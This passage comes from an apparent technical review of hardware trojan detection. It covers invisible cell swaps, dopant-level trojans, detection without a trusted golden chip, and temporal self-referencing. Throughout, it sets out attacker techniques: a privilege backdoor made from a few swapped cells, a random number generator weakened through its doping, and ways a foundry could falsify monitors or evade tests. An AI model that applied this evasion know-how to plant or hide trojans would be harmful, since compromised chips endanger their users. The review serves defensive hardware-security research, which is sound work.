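In all the identical pairs, which Dorschel and colleagues call "invisible inversions", the two cells give opposite outputs. A buffer outputs its input unchanged, and an inverter reverses it. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they agree. A tie-high cell supplies a constant 1, and a tie-low cell a constant 0.

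A method that looks only at vias can't distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places, even with a sharper image of the same layer. Some of the pairs differ slightly in other visible structures, but the researchers doubt that an inspector could use these differences reliably. Exposing the lowest metal layer from the front would help with some similar pairs, though probably not with XOR and XNOR, whose contacts are in the same positions.

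The evidence that newer processes are worse comes from a single 28-nanometre library. Dorschel and colleagues suspect that tighter packing makes cells more uniform and predict that the trend will continue. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found many similar cells but no identical via patterns in a 55-nanometre library. We can infer little from either result about the most advanced chips, whose features are far smaller.

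### How much the newer method improves detection

Dorschel and colleagues turned the score into a detection method. It flags a cell if another type in the library fits its vias clearly better than the type listed in the file. Noise affects this test less, because a stray dot makes a cell fit every type a little worse.

On the original challenge it found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the earlier method had missed. The 28-nanometre images were therefore good enough to reveal those three, and the earlier method missed them because its matching was weak. However, this wasn't a fresh blind test, because the 24 replacements were the same and Moos, who had altered the files, belonged to both teams.

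False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres and from 343 to 91 at 28. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nanometres, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65, where the program misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. The researchers write in their introduction that false alarms fell on three of the four chips, but in their detailed results they fell on only two. The researchers recommend using both methods together, because template matching works better on the 65-nanometre images.

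A harder test used the ten most similar pairs of cell types in each library. The researchers treated every cell of one type as if the file had listed the other, and counted how often the program accepted the false label. At 90 nanometres, the new method caught almost every swap except those in the one identical pair. At 28 nanometres, it missed most swaps in the five identical pairs but did much better on the other five, while the older via comparison failed on all ten. At 65 nanometres, the new method missed at most about a fifth of the swaps for eight pairs and about half for the other two.

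A laboratory therefore has no single miss rate to use in the sampling formulas. At 28 nanometres, the miss rate b may be close to zero for a randomly chosen replacement and close to 1 for an invisible inversion, which an attacker who knows the library will choose.

### A processor with an invisible backdoor

To show what such swaps could do, Dorschel and colleagues designed altered versions of Ibex, an open-source processor core, for the 65- and 28-nanometre processes. Replacing two or three cells made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read passwords and encryption keys that only the operating system should see.

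The researchers didn't manufacture either version. They used the same cell libraries as the 2023 chips, so they already had pictures of nearly all the cells and could judge what an inspector would see. An inspector comparing those pictures with the original file would find the expected cells in the expected places, with no extra logic or changed wiring. The case is stronger at 28 nanometres than at 65, where no two cells had identical patterns.

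Other tests might still catch this backdoor. It has no trigger, so any unprivileged program that tried to open protected memory would expose it. Dorschel and colleagues presume that many functional tests would have difficulty detecting it. That seems doubtful if the buyer runs the standard fault tests, because these check for signals stuck at one value, and the backdoor fixes the result of the privilege check. The researchers acknowledge that a stealthier version would need a trigger and considerably more replacements.

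### Leaving the look-alikes out of the design

The proposed remedy is for the designer to score the whole library before designing the chip, then tell the design software not to use any cell that has an identical-looking partner. At 28 nanometres this ruled out nine cell types. When the researchers redesigned the processor without them, its area grew by 0.013%, and its timing and power changed by less than 0.05%.

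The foundry still has the excluded cells and could put one into the chip. But that cell would look different from the one it replaced, so the inspector would have a good chance of noticing.

This is a cheap and convincing defence against one kind of attack, but designers have to apply it before manufacture, so it can't help chips already in use. Buyers of finished commercial chips also can't control which cells the designer uses. Dorschel and colleagues also want library makers to ensure that no two cell types share a via pattern, which would spare each designer the work.

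However, the foundry usually supplies the library. A designer with detailed drawings of the cells could take the via patterns from those drawings instead of from a chip, but would then be trusting the foundry for them.

### Changes in the doping

An attacker can also leave every cell in place and change the doping, the impurities added to the silicon. These impurities, called dopants, come in a positive and a negative type. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that changing the dopant type in parts of a gate could make its output constant. The altered gate has the same transistors and wires as the original, and every layer that inspectors normally photograph looks the same.

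They applied the idea to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Encryption software uses such numbers as secret keys. The chance of guessing a genuine 128-bit number is one in 2^128. The altered design raises it to one in 2^n, where the attacker chooses n. If n is 32, a computer could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities. The numbers would still pass the generator's built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests for randomness.

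Trojans of this kind and invisible inversions would also defeat full reverse engineering if the analyst inferred each gate's function from its shape. The recovered netlist would contain the gates the designer intended, so it would match the design file.

Becker and colleagues acknowledged that a dedicated set-up might identify the dopants, but thought it impractical for a design with millions of small transistors. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that passive voltage contrast, a technique engineers already used to find faults in chips, can make the dopants visible. The microscope's beam leaves an electric charge on the exposed contacts, and each contact's brightness depends on the type of silicon beneath it. In Sugawara and colleagues' images, differences in brightness between the contacts revealed the hidden circuits.

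Their experiment used a purpose-made chip whose circuits hide their function on the same principle as the trojan. It shows that dopant changes can be seen, but not that a laboratory can check a whole commercial chip this way. Dorschel and colleagues expect uniformly good images of this kind to be costly and difficult to get across an entire die, so they left the technique out of their study. Dopant imaging is probably best suited to small, critical areas such as a random number generator, although the inspector then has to guess where an attacker would strike.

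*He-ion beam imaging for accurate hardware trojan detection* reports that fillers and heavily doped silicon were hard to tell apart in ordinary scanning electron microscope images, so an attacker might exchange one for the other unnoticed. Puschner and colleagues did not have this problem with the 16 cells they added, but those were standard cells with visible vias.

### Sorting images without recovering the netlist

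Other researchers have tried to reduce the work of reverse engineering by having software classify the images. *On Application of One-class SVM to Reverse Engineering-Based Hardware Trojan Detection* (Bao, Forte and Srivastava, 2014) uses a one-class support vector machine, a program that learns from examples of only one kind, here normal circuitry. It treats each example as a point whose coordinates are measured features, draws a boundary around the normal points and flags any new point that falls outside. This suits trojan detection because an analyst may have many examples of normal circuitry but none of the attacker's trojan.

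*On Reverse Engineering-Based Hardware Trojan Detection* takes a second approach, sorting the data into groups by K-means clustering. Bao and colleagues wanted to avoid the expense, manual effort and frequent errors of ordinary reverse engineering. The analyst chooses the number of groups, K, and the program picks a starting centre for each. The program then assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until the groups stop changing.

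Neither method requires the analyst to recover a complete netlist, but both need another source of trust. The accuracy of the boundary depends on the examples used to draw it, and a trojan among them can end up on the normal side. Clustering doesn't identify which group is clean, and it can't separate the chips if an altered mask has put the same change in all of them.

Bao and colleagues report high accuracy for clustering on several public circuits, but these results come from simulation. It is unclear how well the method would handle the dust and stitching errors that caused problems for analysts of real chips.

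### The file needs its own check

Even a perfect comparison would show only that the chip matches the file. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is benign, as do Dorschel and colleagues. If an attacker changes the file on its way to the foundry, the chip will differ from the designer's copy, and the inspector can find the change. But if an attacker gets into the design house and changes the master copy, the chip will match it, and the comparison won't reveal the change.

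The designer therefore has to protect the reference. Dorschel and colleagues recommend restricting access to the design files, logging every change, and sending the layout to the foundry in a way that lets both sides confirm nobody has altered it. These precautions make it harder to tamper with a finished file, but they can't detect a trojan that arrived earlier, such as one inside a purchased circuit block.

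Finding that kind of trojan requires examining the design before manufacture. The two main methods Becker and colleagues describe are testing what the netlist or design code does and formal verification, which mathematically proves that a design has certain properties. The proof covers only the properties someone has specified. Checks on the design also can't detect a change that the foundry makes later, so a buyer needs to check both the design and the finished chips.

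The comparison requires the layout file, which most buyers of commercial chips don't have. A state inspecting a rival's chips wouldn't have it either unless the rival disclosed it.

But a partial file can be enough for the comparison. The files that Puschner and colleagues published contain only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label for its type. With these, an analyst can check more than three million cells without knowing what any of them does. If the designer had included a backdoor, its cells would also be in the file, and the chip would still match.

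## Can a simulation replace the clean chip?

A designer can also get the fingerprint from simulation, without taking any chip apart. Software can use the design file to predict how much current a clean chip should draw or how quickly its signals should travel, and a tester can compare these predictions with measurements of the finished chips. But the software also needs a description of how the manufactured transistors behave, and the foundry writes that description.

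### Why a raw simulation fails

Engineers simulate circuits with programs such as SPICE, which calculates the voltages and currents in each transistor. The foundry supplies a SPICE model of its manufacturing process. Library makers use this model to work out the delay of each standard cell, and timing software adds up the delays along each path through the chip.

These predictions are often wrong even if everyone is honest. As *LASCA* explains, a foundry releases its model soon after a new process is ready for production, with a safety margin so that most chips will work. It then keeps improving the process, so the real transistors increasingly differ from the model. Timing software adds another margin by assuming a poor power supply everywhere on the chip, although most paths have a better one. Real chips therefore tend to be faster than the simulation predicts.

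An attacker can hide a trojan in the difference between the simulated delay and the real one. Suppose the simulation predicts that a signal will take 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to travel along a path, but the manufacturing process has become 5% faster, so a clean chip takes 950. If the attacker adds a gate with a delay of 45 picoseconds, the signal takes 995, which is still faster than predicted.

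Drift affects some paths more than others, so subtracting a fixed amount from every prediction doesn't solve this. A path with long wires may change less than one with many small gates. The tester needs a separate correction for each path or chip, and has to get it from manufactured chips that may contain trojans.

### Correcting the simulation with process monitors

In *Hardware Trojan detection through golden chip-free statistical side-channel fingerprinting* (2014), Liu, Huang and Makris took the correction from process control monitors, which are simple test structures that show how the manufacturing process turned out. One common type is a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters that switches faster if the transistors are faster. Foundries usually place monitors on the die or in the kerf, the strip between dies that the saw later cuts through.

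The method has five steps:

1. Simulate many virtual chips. For each one, the program picks transistor properties at random from the range in the foundry's model. It then calculates the monitor readings, m, and the side-channel fingerprint, s.
2. Learn how the readings predict the fingerprint. A statistical program finds a function g for which s ≈ g(m) across the virtual chips.
3. Replace the simulated readings with readings from the real wafers. The function then gives the fingerprints that clean chips from those wafers should have.
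4. Model the tails of the distribution. Simulations produce few extreme chips (about three in 1,000 lie more than three standard deviations from the average in a normal distribution), so the program estimates how the distribution continues beyond them.
5. Draw a boundary around the expected fingerprints. A chip whose measured fingerprint falls outside this trusted region is suspect.

The tester never uses a suspect chip's own fingerprint to set the boundary, so a trojan in the main circuit can't affect the reference unless it also changes the monitors.

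### Results from a wireless chip

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a fabricated chip that encrypts data and sends it by radio. Antonopoulos, Kapatsori and Makris describe the chip and its two trojans in a chapter of *The Hardware Trojan War* (Bhunia and Tehranipoor, 2018). Both trojans read the 128-bit encryption key one bit at a time and leak it through tiny changes in the radio signal, so each 128-bit block of encrypted data also carries the whole key.

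The first trojan adds one transistor to the transmitter's power amplifier, which slightly raises the output power whenever the key bit is 0. The second adds two transistors to each of the circuits that generate radio pulses, which raises the frequency instead of the power. An attacker with an antenna and an oscilloscope can read the key from either signal. The changes are small enough to look like process variation. At each moment of the transmission, the trojaned chips' power stayed within three standard deviations of the clean chips' average.

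The researchers first tried fingerprinting with golden chips. They measured the transmission power of 40 clean chips and 40 of each trojaned version while each chip sent the same six blocks of data. The three groups overlapped in the raw measurements. The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which works much like the Karhunen-Loève expansion in the original fingerprinting study, and drew the smallest ellipsoid that contained the clean chips. The three groups were now clearly separate. The analysis picks up the same regular pattern that the attacker needs to read the key.

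Liu and colleagues obtained a trusted region without golden chips, and they describe it as almost as effective as one built with them. This is better evidence than a simulation could give, because the method had to work despite real differences between the foundry's model and its chips.

The test conditions were favourable, though. *Silicon Demonstration Of Hardware Trojan Design And Detection In Wireless Cryptographic Ics* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, made the chips in a 0.35-micrometre process, whose features are more than ten times as large as those of a 28-nanometre chip. Radio circuits may also be unusually easy to check. The dissertation *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs* notes that their signals are closely related, so a change to one is likely to disturb the rest.

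Both trojans were also leaking the key while the researchers took their measurements. Antonopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a trojan can easily evade this kind of test if it stays dormant until the chip is in normal use.

### Simulated layouts and electromagnetic emissions

*Hardware Trojan Detection Leveraging a Novel Golden Layout Model Towards Practical Applications* proposes a reference based on the layout. The researchers simulated the voltage variations that a clean layout should produce, then adjusted the model until it closely matched measurements from silicon. A clustering program identified the trojaned chips in a set of manufactured ones.

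If the chips used for calibration contain the trojan, matching the model to them can make the trojan's effect part of the reference, a risk that Liu and colleagues' method mostly avoids. The tester should therefore let calibration change only properties that process drift could plausibly change, such as transistor speed.

*Hardware Trojan Detection Through Chip-Free Electromagnetic Side-Channel Statistical Analysis* (He, Zhao, Guo and Jin, 2017) starts from the design code instead of the layout. Each signal change draws current, which produces an electromagnetic emission, so a simulation of the chip's activity can predict the pattern of emissions. The researchers compared predicted and measured frequency spectra, using K-means clustering to separate clean designs from trojaned ones. They report detecting every dormant trojan in two sets of public test circuits.

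They ran these circuits on FPGAs, chips that users can configure after manufacture. This is a convenient way to test many trojans, but it doesn't cover the case of a hostile foundry. The researchers loaded each trojan into an ordinary chip themselves, so nobody had altered the manufacturing process or the data about it.

### Learning the drift from thousands of paths

LASCA argues against relying on process monitors because a chip has only a few of them. They give a rough idea of whether its transistors are fast or slow but don't capture the behaviour of every type of gate and wire. LASCA also argues that power measurements miss small trojans. That criticism doesn't fit the wireless chip, where a single transistor in the power amplifier was enough to affect the measurements, but it is reasonable for a trojan made of a few gates inside a large digital circuit.

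They instead measure thousands of ordinary paths on the suspect chips to learn how far off the simulation is. For each path, the tester raises the clock frequency in small steps until the path fails, which reveals its delay. A neural network then learns to predict the difference between the simulated and measured delays from 48 facts about each path, such as the number of gates of each strength and the length of wire on each metal layer.

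The tester then calculates what remains unexplained:

unexplained delay = measured delay − (simulated delay + learned correction)

A path is suspect if its unexplained delay exceeds four standard deviations of the network's errors. To reduce the effect of process variation, the tester sorts the chips into fast, normal and slow groups, trains a network for each group and averages each path's delay over many chips. Averaging over 100 chips reduces independent random variation by a factor of ten.

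The researchers had no manufactured chips, so they simulated three designs in a 32-nanometre process. They imitated drift by changing the speed of the transistors and the electrical properties of the wiring by 5%. In each design they altered 720 paths, half with a trojan's trigger and half with its payload.

| Simulated design | Payloads detected, slow chips | Typical chips | Fast chips |
|---|---|---|---|
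| Encryption circuit (AES128) | 88.6% | 87.8% | 86.1% |
| Network controller (Ethernet) | 87.3% | 85.5% | 88.6% |
| Test circuit S38417 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 80.3% |

The method was worse at finding triggers than payloads, because a trigger slows a path less than a payload's extra gate does. For the fast chips, the four-standard-deviation threshold was between 27 and 39 picoseconds. A typical two-input gate adds about 45 picoseconds, so most payloads exceeded the threshold. The best threshold for triggers would have been 15 to 17 picoseconds, but the researchers could work that out only because they knew where the triggers were.

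Detecting either part exposes the trojan, so the overall chance of catching it is higher than the detection rate for one part. *Golden-Chip Free Side Channel Delay Analysis Test* (2021), a dissertation by LASCA's first author, Ashkan Vakil, also reports nearly 90% detection in simulation.

The method's false-alarm rate is harder to judge because the units are unclear. LASCA reports false-positive values of 0.11 to 0.39 for the three groups of chips. The table labels its values as percentages, but some of the detection rates in it are fractions. If a tester checked 100,000 clean paths, these values would mean 110 to 390 false alarms if they are percentages, and 11,000 to 39,000 if they are fractions.

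The averaging also works only if the trojan is in nearly every chip, which the researchers assume. If an attacker infected one chip in ten, a gate that adds 45 picoseconds would raise the average by only 4.5 picoseconds, far below the threshold. The method also doesn't time very short paths, which it leaves to a separate power test, or any wire for which the software can't generate a suitable timing test.

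### Adding delay sensors to the chip

A designer can instead build extra reference structures into the chip. Li, Davoodi and Tehranipoor, in *A Sensor-Assisted Self-Authentication Framework for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2012), proposed adding copies of short sequences of gates that occur often in the design. Each copy is a delay sensor placed close to the gates it represents, so that process variation affects both in much the same way.

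To choose the sensors, software writes the delay of each sequence as:

D = μ + a · X

Here μ is the expected delay, X is a list of variations in the transistors' properties, and a gives the sequence's sensitivity to each of them. If two sequences have nearly the same sensitivities, one sensor can represent both. The software looks for a set of sensors that covers as much of the circuit as possible within the space available.

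When the chip comes back, the tester measures the sensors and a selection of ordinary paths. For each path, the measured sensor delays replace the simulated delays of the parts they represent, and simulation supplies the rest. This gives a predicted range of delays, narrower than simulation alone would give because less of the path is uncertain. If the measured range lies entirely above the predicted one, the path probably contains a trojan, and if it lies entirely below, someone has probably slowed a sensor.

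Li and colleagues simulated ten public test circuits in a 90-nanometre process. Each trojan was a chain of inverters that added 3% to 10% of the circuit's delay. They tried 30 trojan delays on each path across 10,000 virtual chips, and assumed a 5% error in measuring path delays.

| Where the trojan was | Detection with sensors | Detection without sensors |
|---|---|---|
| On a path in the design | 50–85% | 48–75% |
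| In a sensor | 58–97% | 0–4% |

In the remaining cases the ranges overlapped, and the result was inconclusive. Averaged over the ten circuits, the detection rate on design paths was about 71% with sensors and 65% without. Most of the detection therefore came from the simulated timing model, and the sensors added about 6 percentage points. The sensors' area was 10% to 15% of the logic cells' area, not counting any circuitry needed to measure them.

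The 0–4% in the last column was probably due to chance. Without sensors, a trojan in a sensor affects neither the measured path nor its prediction, so these cases are effectively false alarms.

Detection weakens if the attacker alters both the path and its sensor. Suppose the predicted range for a path is 980 to 1,020 picoseconds, and a trojan raises the measured range to between 1,050 and 1,090. The ranges don't overlap, so the tester notices. If the attacker also slows the sensor by 60 picoseconds, the predicted range becomes 1,040 to 1,080, and the trojan looks like normal variation. Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but didn't simulate it, so their results don't include a detection rate for the attack a careful foundry would prefer.

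However, a tester might notice the attack, because one sensor usually represents sequences on several paths. Slowing it to hide a trojan on one path raises the predicted delays for the others, so those paths would seem suspiciously fast. The foundry would have to slow them too, or hope that the tester didn't measure them.

### What a hostile foundry would have to falsify

These methods still depend on information or structures from the untrusted foundry. Even the sensitivities in Li and colleagues' formula come from data about the foundry's process. The experiments show that measurements can correct ordinary errors in a simulation, but none tested a foundry that deliberately falsified its model or its monitors.

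| Method | What comes from the foundry | What it would have to falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Process model and monitors | Monitor readings, shifted to match the trojan's effect on the fingerprint |
| *LASCA* | Cell delay data and the measured chips | Delays on the altered paths, so that they fit the pattern of the others |
| Li and colleagues | Delay sensitivities and sensors | Sensor delays, without spoiling the predictions for clean paths |

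The easiest lie may be to exaggerate process variation. If the model doubles the true spread of a chip's power consumption, a trusted region based on it could be about twice as wide, making a trojan easier to miss. A buyer with monitor readings from many wafers might notice that they vary less than the model predicts, but readings from only a few wafers probably wouldn't be enough to tell.

Falsifying the monitors is harder if the buyer measures them. Suppose a trojan raises a chip's power consumption by 2%. To hide this, the foundry would need to alter the monitors so that their readings predict the extra 2% while still following the natural differences between wafers. If the fingerprint includes several measurements, the altered readings have to predict the right change in each. They also have to agree with other properties the buyer can check, such as the chip's maximum speed.

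Who takes the readings therefore matters. Cutting up the wafer destroys monitors in the kerf, so a buyer who receives separate dies must rely on the foundry for the monitors' readings. The foundry could invent consistent numbers without altering any hardware. A buyer who doesn't trust the foundry should ask for uncut wafers or put the monitors on the die, and measure the monitors in a laboratory the foundry doesn't control.

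In another chapter of *The Hardware Trojan War*, Davoodi argues that a monitor is still easier to vouch for than a whole chip, because monitors are small, standard structures and a process engineer can more easily tell whether one is behaving correctly. This is a good argument if the engineer works for the buyer. But the foundry's own engineer may be part of the attack. In the same book, Plusquellic and Saqib list both process control and the probing of test structures among the points where an attacker could intervene.

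A laboratory could strengthen Davoodi's argument by imaging the monitors. A ring oscillator contains few gates, so checking it against the layout file takes far less work than checking a whole processor. But the laboratory would also need a method that shows dopants, because a change in doping could alter the oscillator's speed.

LASCA uses so many paths as monitors that the foundry can't easily falsify them all. The researchers put up to 40 trojaned paths into the training data, and accuracy hardly changed because thousands of clean paths outweighed them. A foundry could still try to cancel a trojan's delay by speeding up other gates on the same path. LASCA allows for testing several paths through each wire, so the foundry would have to balance the delays on all of them. The foundry could instead slow every path that shares some feature the network uses, such as long wires on one metal layer.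 The network would learn the slowdown as drift, and a small trojan on one of those paths would no longer stand out.

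## Can a chip be compared with itself?

In self-referencing, the suspect chip serves as its own reference. The tester compares one region of the chip with another, one signal path with a similar path, or the same circuit at two times. Much of the process variation affects both measurements equally, so it cancels out. To compare regions or paths, the tester still has to know how the two measurements should relate in a clean chip. Comparing the same circuit at two times doesn't require this knowledge, but it misses a trojan that behaves the same way both times.

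### Comparing two regions

*Self-Referencing* (Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2010) proposed comparing the supply currents of different regions of the same chip. It begins with a small arithmetic unit with an adder, a subtractor, a multiplier and a shifter. The instruction code determines which of the four runs, so the tester can run one while the others stay mostly idle. The adder's and subtractor's currents rise and fall together from chip to chip, and a trojan in the subtractor disturbs this relationship.

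Du and colleagues express the relationship as a "region slope":

S_ij = (I_i − I_j) / I_i

Here I_i and I_j are the currents the tester measures when regions i and j are active. Suppose the first region draws 1,000 units and the second draws 800, which gives a slope of 0.200. On another die, all the transistors conduct 10% better, so the currents are 1,100 and 880, and the slope is still 0.200. If a trojan adds 8 units to the second region of the first die, the slope falls to 0.192. A tester who measured only the second region would have to notice those 8 units against the 80-unit difference between two clean dies.

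The cancellation follows from how the current depends on a transistor's threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on. Du and colleagues approximate the current of a switching gate as k(V_DD − V_T)², where V_DD is the supply voltage, V_T the threshold voltage and k a constant. Suppose the process raises every threshold on the die by the same amount, δ. If n_i gates switch in region i and n_j in region j, the currents are:

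I_i = n_i · k(V_DD − V_T − δ)²

I_j = n_j · k(V_DD − V_T − δ)²

The factor that contains δ is the same in both, so it drops out of the slope:

S_ij = (n_i − n_j) / n_i

The slope therefore depends only on how many gates switch, which the design determines. A trojan's gates add to one of the counts.

Two other kinds of variation don't cancel as completely. One is random differences between individual gates, which largely average out when many gates switch together. Their relative effect on the total shrinks with the square root of the number of gates, so with 50 gates it is about a seventh as large as with one. In Du and colleagues' simulations, 50 gates were enough for this averaging to work.

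Whole regions can also differ from each other, and averaging doesn't reduce that difference. If the second region conducts 1% better than the first, it draws 808 units and the slope is 0.192, the same as with the trojan. Comparing neighbouring regions reduces this error because they tend to vary in similar ways.

### Region comparison still needs a clean example

To test a whole chip, Du and colleagues calculate the slope for every pair of regions. They add up the squared differences between these slopes and those of a typical clean chip, and flag the tested chip if the total exceeds a threshold.

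They simulated 500 clean and 500 infected chips for each of two designs, an arithmetic unit and a digital filter, in a 70-nanometre process. The trojan took up less than 0.01% of the area. The method detected 94.1% of the infected arithmetic units and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the clean ones. For the filter, it detected 93.4% and raised false alarms on 2.28%. These percentages can't all be simple counts, because 94.1% of 500 is 470.5 chips. They may come from curves fitted to the results.

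The rates may also be optimistic. Du and colleagues list variation between chips and random variation between gates in their simulations, but not variation between regions of a chip, which is the kind that can be mistaken for a trojan.

A test on real hardware does include regional variation. The researchers loaded a small processor into ten FPGAs from the same lot and added a trojan, a 16-bit shift register that occupied 0.08% of the area, to two of them. The slopes revealed both infected chips. The researchers also repeated the comparison inside the arithmetic unit and traced the trojan to the subtractor, which they couldn't have done by measuring the whole chip.

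However, the limits for a normal slope came from measurements of the eight clean chips, including the two used in the test. Neither of those two could fall outside limits based partly on its own measurements, so the test provides no evidence about false alarms.

Du and colleagues write that a tester can get the limits from extensive simulations or from several chips known to be golden. Their method removes much of the process variation, but the tester still needs to know a clean chip's slopes.

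Simulation probably predicts slopes more accurately than currents. A model that overestimates every current by 5% still gives the right slope, but one that is right about adders and wrong about multipliers gives the wrong slope. Using golden chips instead brings back the original problem of finding some.

An attacker who knows the method could also add circuitry to both regions. In the example, adding 10 units to the first region and 8 to the second gives currents of 1,010 and 808, and the slope is 0.200 again. The attacker would have to keep this balance for every pair of regions and every set of inputs the tester might use, which gets harder as the tester divides the chip into smaller regions.

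### Comparing the same circuit at two times

A year later, several of the same researchers removed the need for the clean slopes. In *TeSR*, Narasimhan, Wang and colleagues (2011) compared a chip's current at two different times, a method they called temporal self-referencing. *Golden-Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity* (2017) develops the method further and adds experiments.

A digital circuit's state is the set of values in its storage elements. In each clock cycle, the state and the inputs determine which gates switch. If the tester puts a clean circuit into the same state twice and applies the same inputs, the same gates should switch and draw the same current, apart from measurement noise. A trojan with its own storage elements may be in a different state the second time, so the current may differ.

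A trojan might count clock cycles in binary. If it counts from 0 to 4 during the first recording, the number of its bits that change in each cycle is 1, 2, 1 and 3. If it counts from 5 to 9 during the second, the numbers are 2, 1, 4 and 1. The main circuit does the same work both times, so the difference between the recordings comes from the counter.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a starting state that the circuit can reach by many routes.
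2. Apply a sequence of inputs and record the average current in each clock cycle. Software picks inputs that repeatedly set rarely active wires to their rare values, since a trigger is likely to be connected to such wires.
3. Bring the circuit back to the starting state with further inputs. Resetting the chip could reset the trojan too.
4. Apply the original sequence again and record the current.
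5. Calculate the distance between the two recordings. If it is larger than measurement noise can explain, the chip probably contains a trojan.

The four-part sum for a power measurement shows why this needs no golden chip. The common consumption C and the effect of process variation V are the same in both recordings, so subtracting one recording from the other leaves:

first − second = (N₁ − N₂) + (T₁ − T₂)

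The tester can hold the suspect chip in its reset state to measure the noise, N. Any difference beyond that noise has to come from the trojan. The method doesn't need the foundry's process model, and it works even if the foundry has infected every chip, because the tester never compares one chip with another. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* also uses recordings from a single chip, but sorts them statistically instead of repeating a state.

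The tester still has to trust the design. To return the circuit to the same state, the tester needs a complete list of its storage elements and has to know which inputs lead to which states, and both come from the design files. If those files already contained a trojan, its storage elements would be on the list, so the tester would restore them along with everything else and the two recordings would match. The 2017 article therefore assumes that the design code is trustworthy and that the attacker acts later.

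### How small a trojan it can detect

For the 2017 article, the researchers simulated three designs of about 20,000 gates each in a 70-nanometre process: an encryption circuit, an integer execution unit (the part of a processor that does whole-number arithmetic) and a complete small processor. They added noise with the same characteristics as noise they had recorded on real equipment. They tested each design with three trojans: a counter, a state machine with six storage elements that responded to rare values inside the circuit, and a 20-element shift register of a type that can leak an encryption key.

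| Design | Difference with no trojan (microamperes) | Counter | State machine | Shift register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer execution unit | 2.68 | 47.26 | 214.30 | 89.88 |
| Encryption circuit | 3.11 | 87.09 | 215.30 | 78.28 |
| Processor | 2.96 | 4.10 | 33.90 | 33.63 |

In eight of the nine infected designs, the difference was more than ten times as large as in the clean version. The exception was the counter in the processor, where the difference was 4.10 microamperes, compared with 2.96 in the clean version. A tester could easily miss that one by setting the threshold slightly too high.

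Another experiment measured how much removing process variation improves the method. In the execution unit, variation between chips changed the current by up to 1,600 microamperes. Adjusting each chip's measurement for its overall speed reduced this to about 84 microamperes, low enough to detect counters with more than 14 storage elements. Comparing the chip with itself left only about 2.8 microamperes of measurement noise, so counters with more than two storage elements could be detected.

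They argue that anything smaller would fire within four cycles, so ordinary testing would find it. This is true of a counter that advances on every cycle, but a two-element trojan that advances only on a rare event could stay dormant through a long test.

The researchers also tried the method on three FPGAs loaded with the processor, one of them infected with an 8-bit counter. When they compared each chip's current with itself, the differences were microamperes for the two clean chips and milliamperes for the infected one. This gap was much wider than in the simulated processor, perhaps because FPGAs use considerably more current than custom chips to do the same work. The experiment shows that the effect is measurable on real hardware, but one infected chip is too few to estimate a detection rate.

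### Trojans with no memory

The method cannot detect a trojan that has no storage elements. The output of such a trojan, called combinational, depends only on its current inputs, so if the tester repeats the chip's state and inputs, the trojan switches the same way and the recordings match. The method also misses a cell that the foundry has swapped for its opposite or a gate whose doping it has changed, since neither adds memory.

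Li and colleagues, who proposed delay sensors on the chip instead, objected in 2012 that the temporal method applies only to large trojans with storage elements. The 2017 results show that the trojan need not be large, since the simulated counters were small. The 2017 researchers accept that it must have storage elements, and they recommend combining their method with functional tests, which try to trigger the trojan and look for wrong outputs.

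That is reasonable for a combinational trojan with a simple trigger, because it is easier to produce a few rare values at once than a long sequence of events. It is less convincing for a trigger that compares 64 signals with a secret value, which random tests would almost never match.

*Taming Combinational Trojan Detection Challenges with Self-Referencing Adaptive Test Patterns* (2020) addresses the same gap by adapting the test inputs to each chip's characteristics. This is meant to overcome process variation without changing the design.

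### Trojans that stay in their first state

Some trojans have storage elements that rarely change state. For example, a trigger may be designed so that it requires three particular values in three consecutive cycles and returns to its first state whenever it receives anything else. During a test it will almost always be in that first state, so both recordings start with the trojan in the same state.

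One method uses a special test mode that freezes the circuit's own storage elements. The tester applies each input for three cycles in a row. The gates respond to the new input in the first cycle, so a clean circuit should show no switching in the second and third. The test mode doesn't freeze the trojan's storage elements, because the foundry added the trojan after the design was complete. If the input changes the trojan's state in the first cycle, the state may change again in the second or third, and that switching will show up in the current.

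A foundry that recognised the test mode could make the trojan freeze as well. The researchers therefore blend the freezing logic into the rest of the circuit, and the tester turns it on with a secret sequence of inputs that never occurs in normal use. This makes the test mode harder to find, but a foundry that fully reverse-engineered the design might still find it.

The freezing mode also helps the tester see a step only if the trojan has taken it. If the first step requires one particular 32-bit value, a random input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of causing it. The designer has to add the mode before manufacture, so it doesn't help with chips that already exist. The article describes the mode but doesn't report an experiment with it.

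### Trojans that keep in step with the test

An attacker could also try to make the trojan start both recordings in the same state. Many chips contain a scan chain, test circuitry that lets a tester load any values into the storage elements. Loading the starting state this way is quick, but the signal that turns on the scan chain is easy to identify, and the attacker can use it to reset the trojan.

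The researchers therefore take all measurements in normal operation. They use the scan chain only to load different nearby states, and then guide the circuit to the starting state by routes of different lengths. Suppose a trojan's counter restarts whenever the tester uses the scan chain. If both routes took 20 cycles, the counter would be at 20 at the start of both measurements, but if one took 21, the counter's starting values would differ.

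A more elaborate trojan could copy the main circuit's sequence of states, so that it returns to its first state whenever the circuit does. The researchers consider this very unlikely because the copy would have to be about as complex as the original, which would make it easy to find by other means. They offer a proof that a simpler copy would lose synchronization with the circuit. They also argue that an attacker wouldn't know which detection method the buyer planned to use.

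The argument from size is stronger than the one from secrecy, because the method has been public since 2011. But an attacker may not need a complete copy. A small circuit could clear the trojan's storage elements whenever the main circuit passes through a common state, such as idling. Any test that started from that state would then produce two identical recordings. The tester can make this evasion harder by starting from several different states, as the procedure already recommends.

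### Noise and circuits that never repeat

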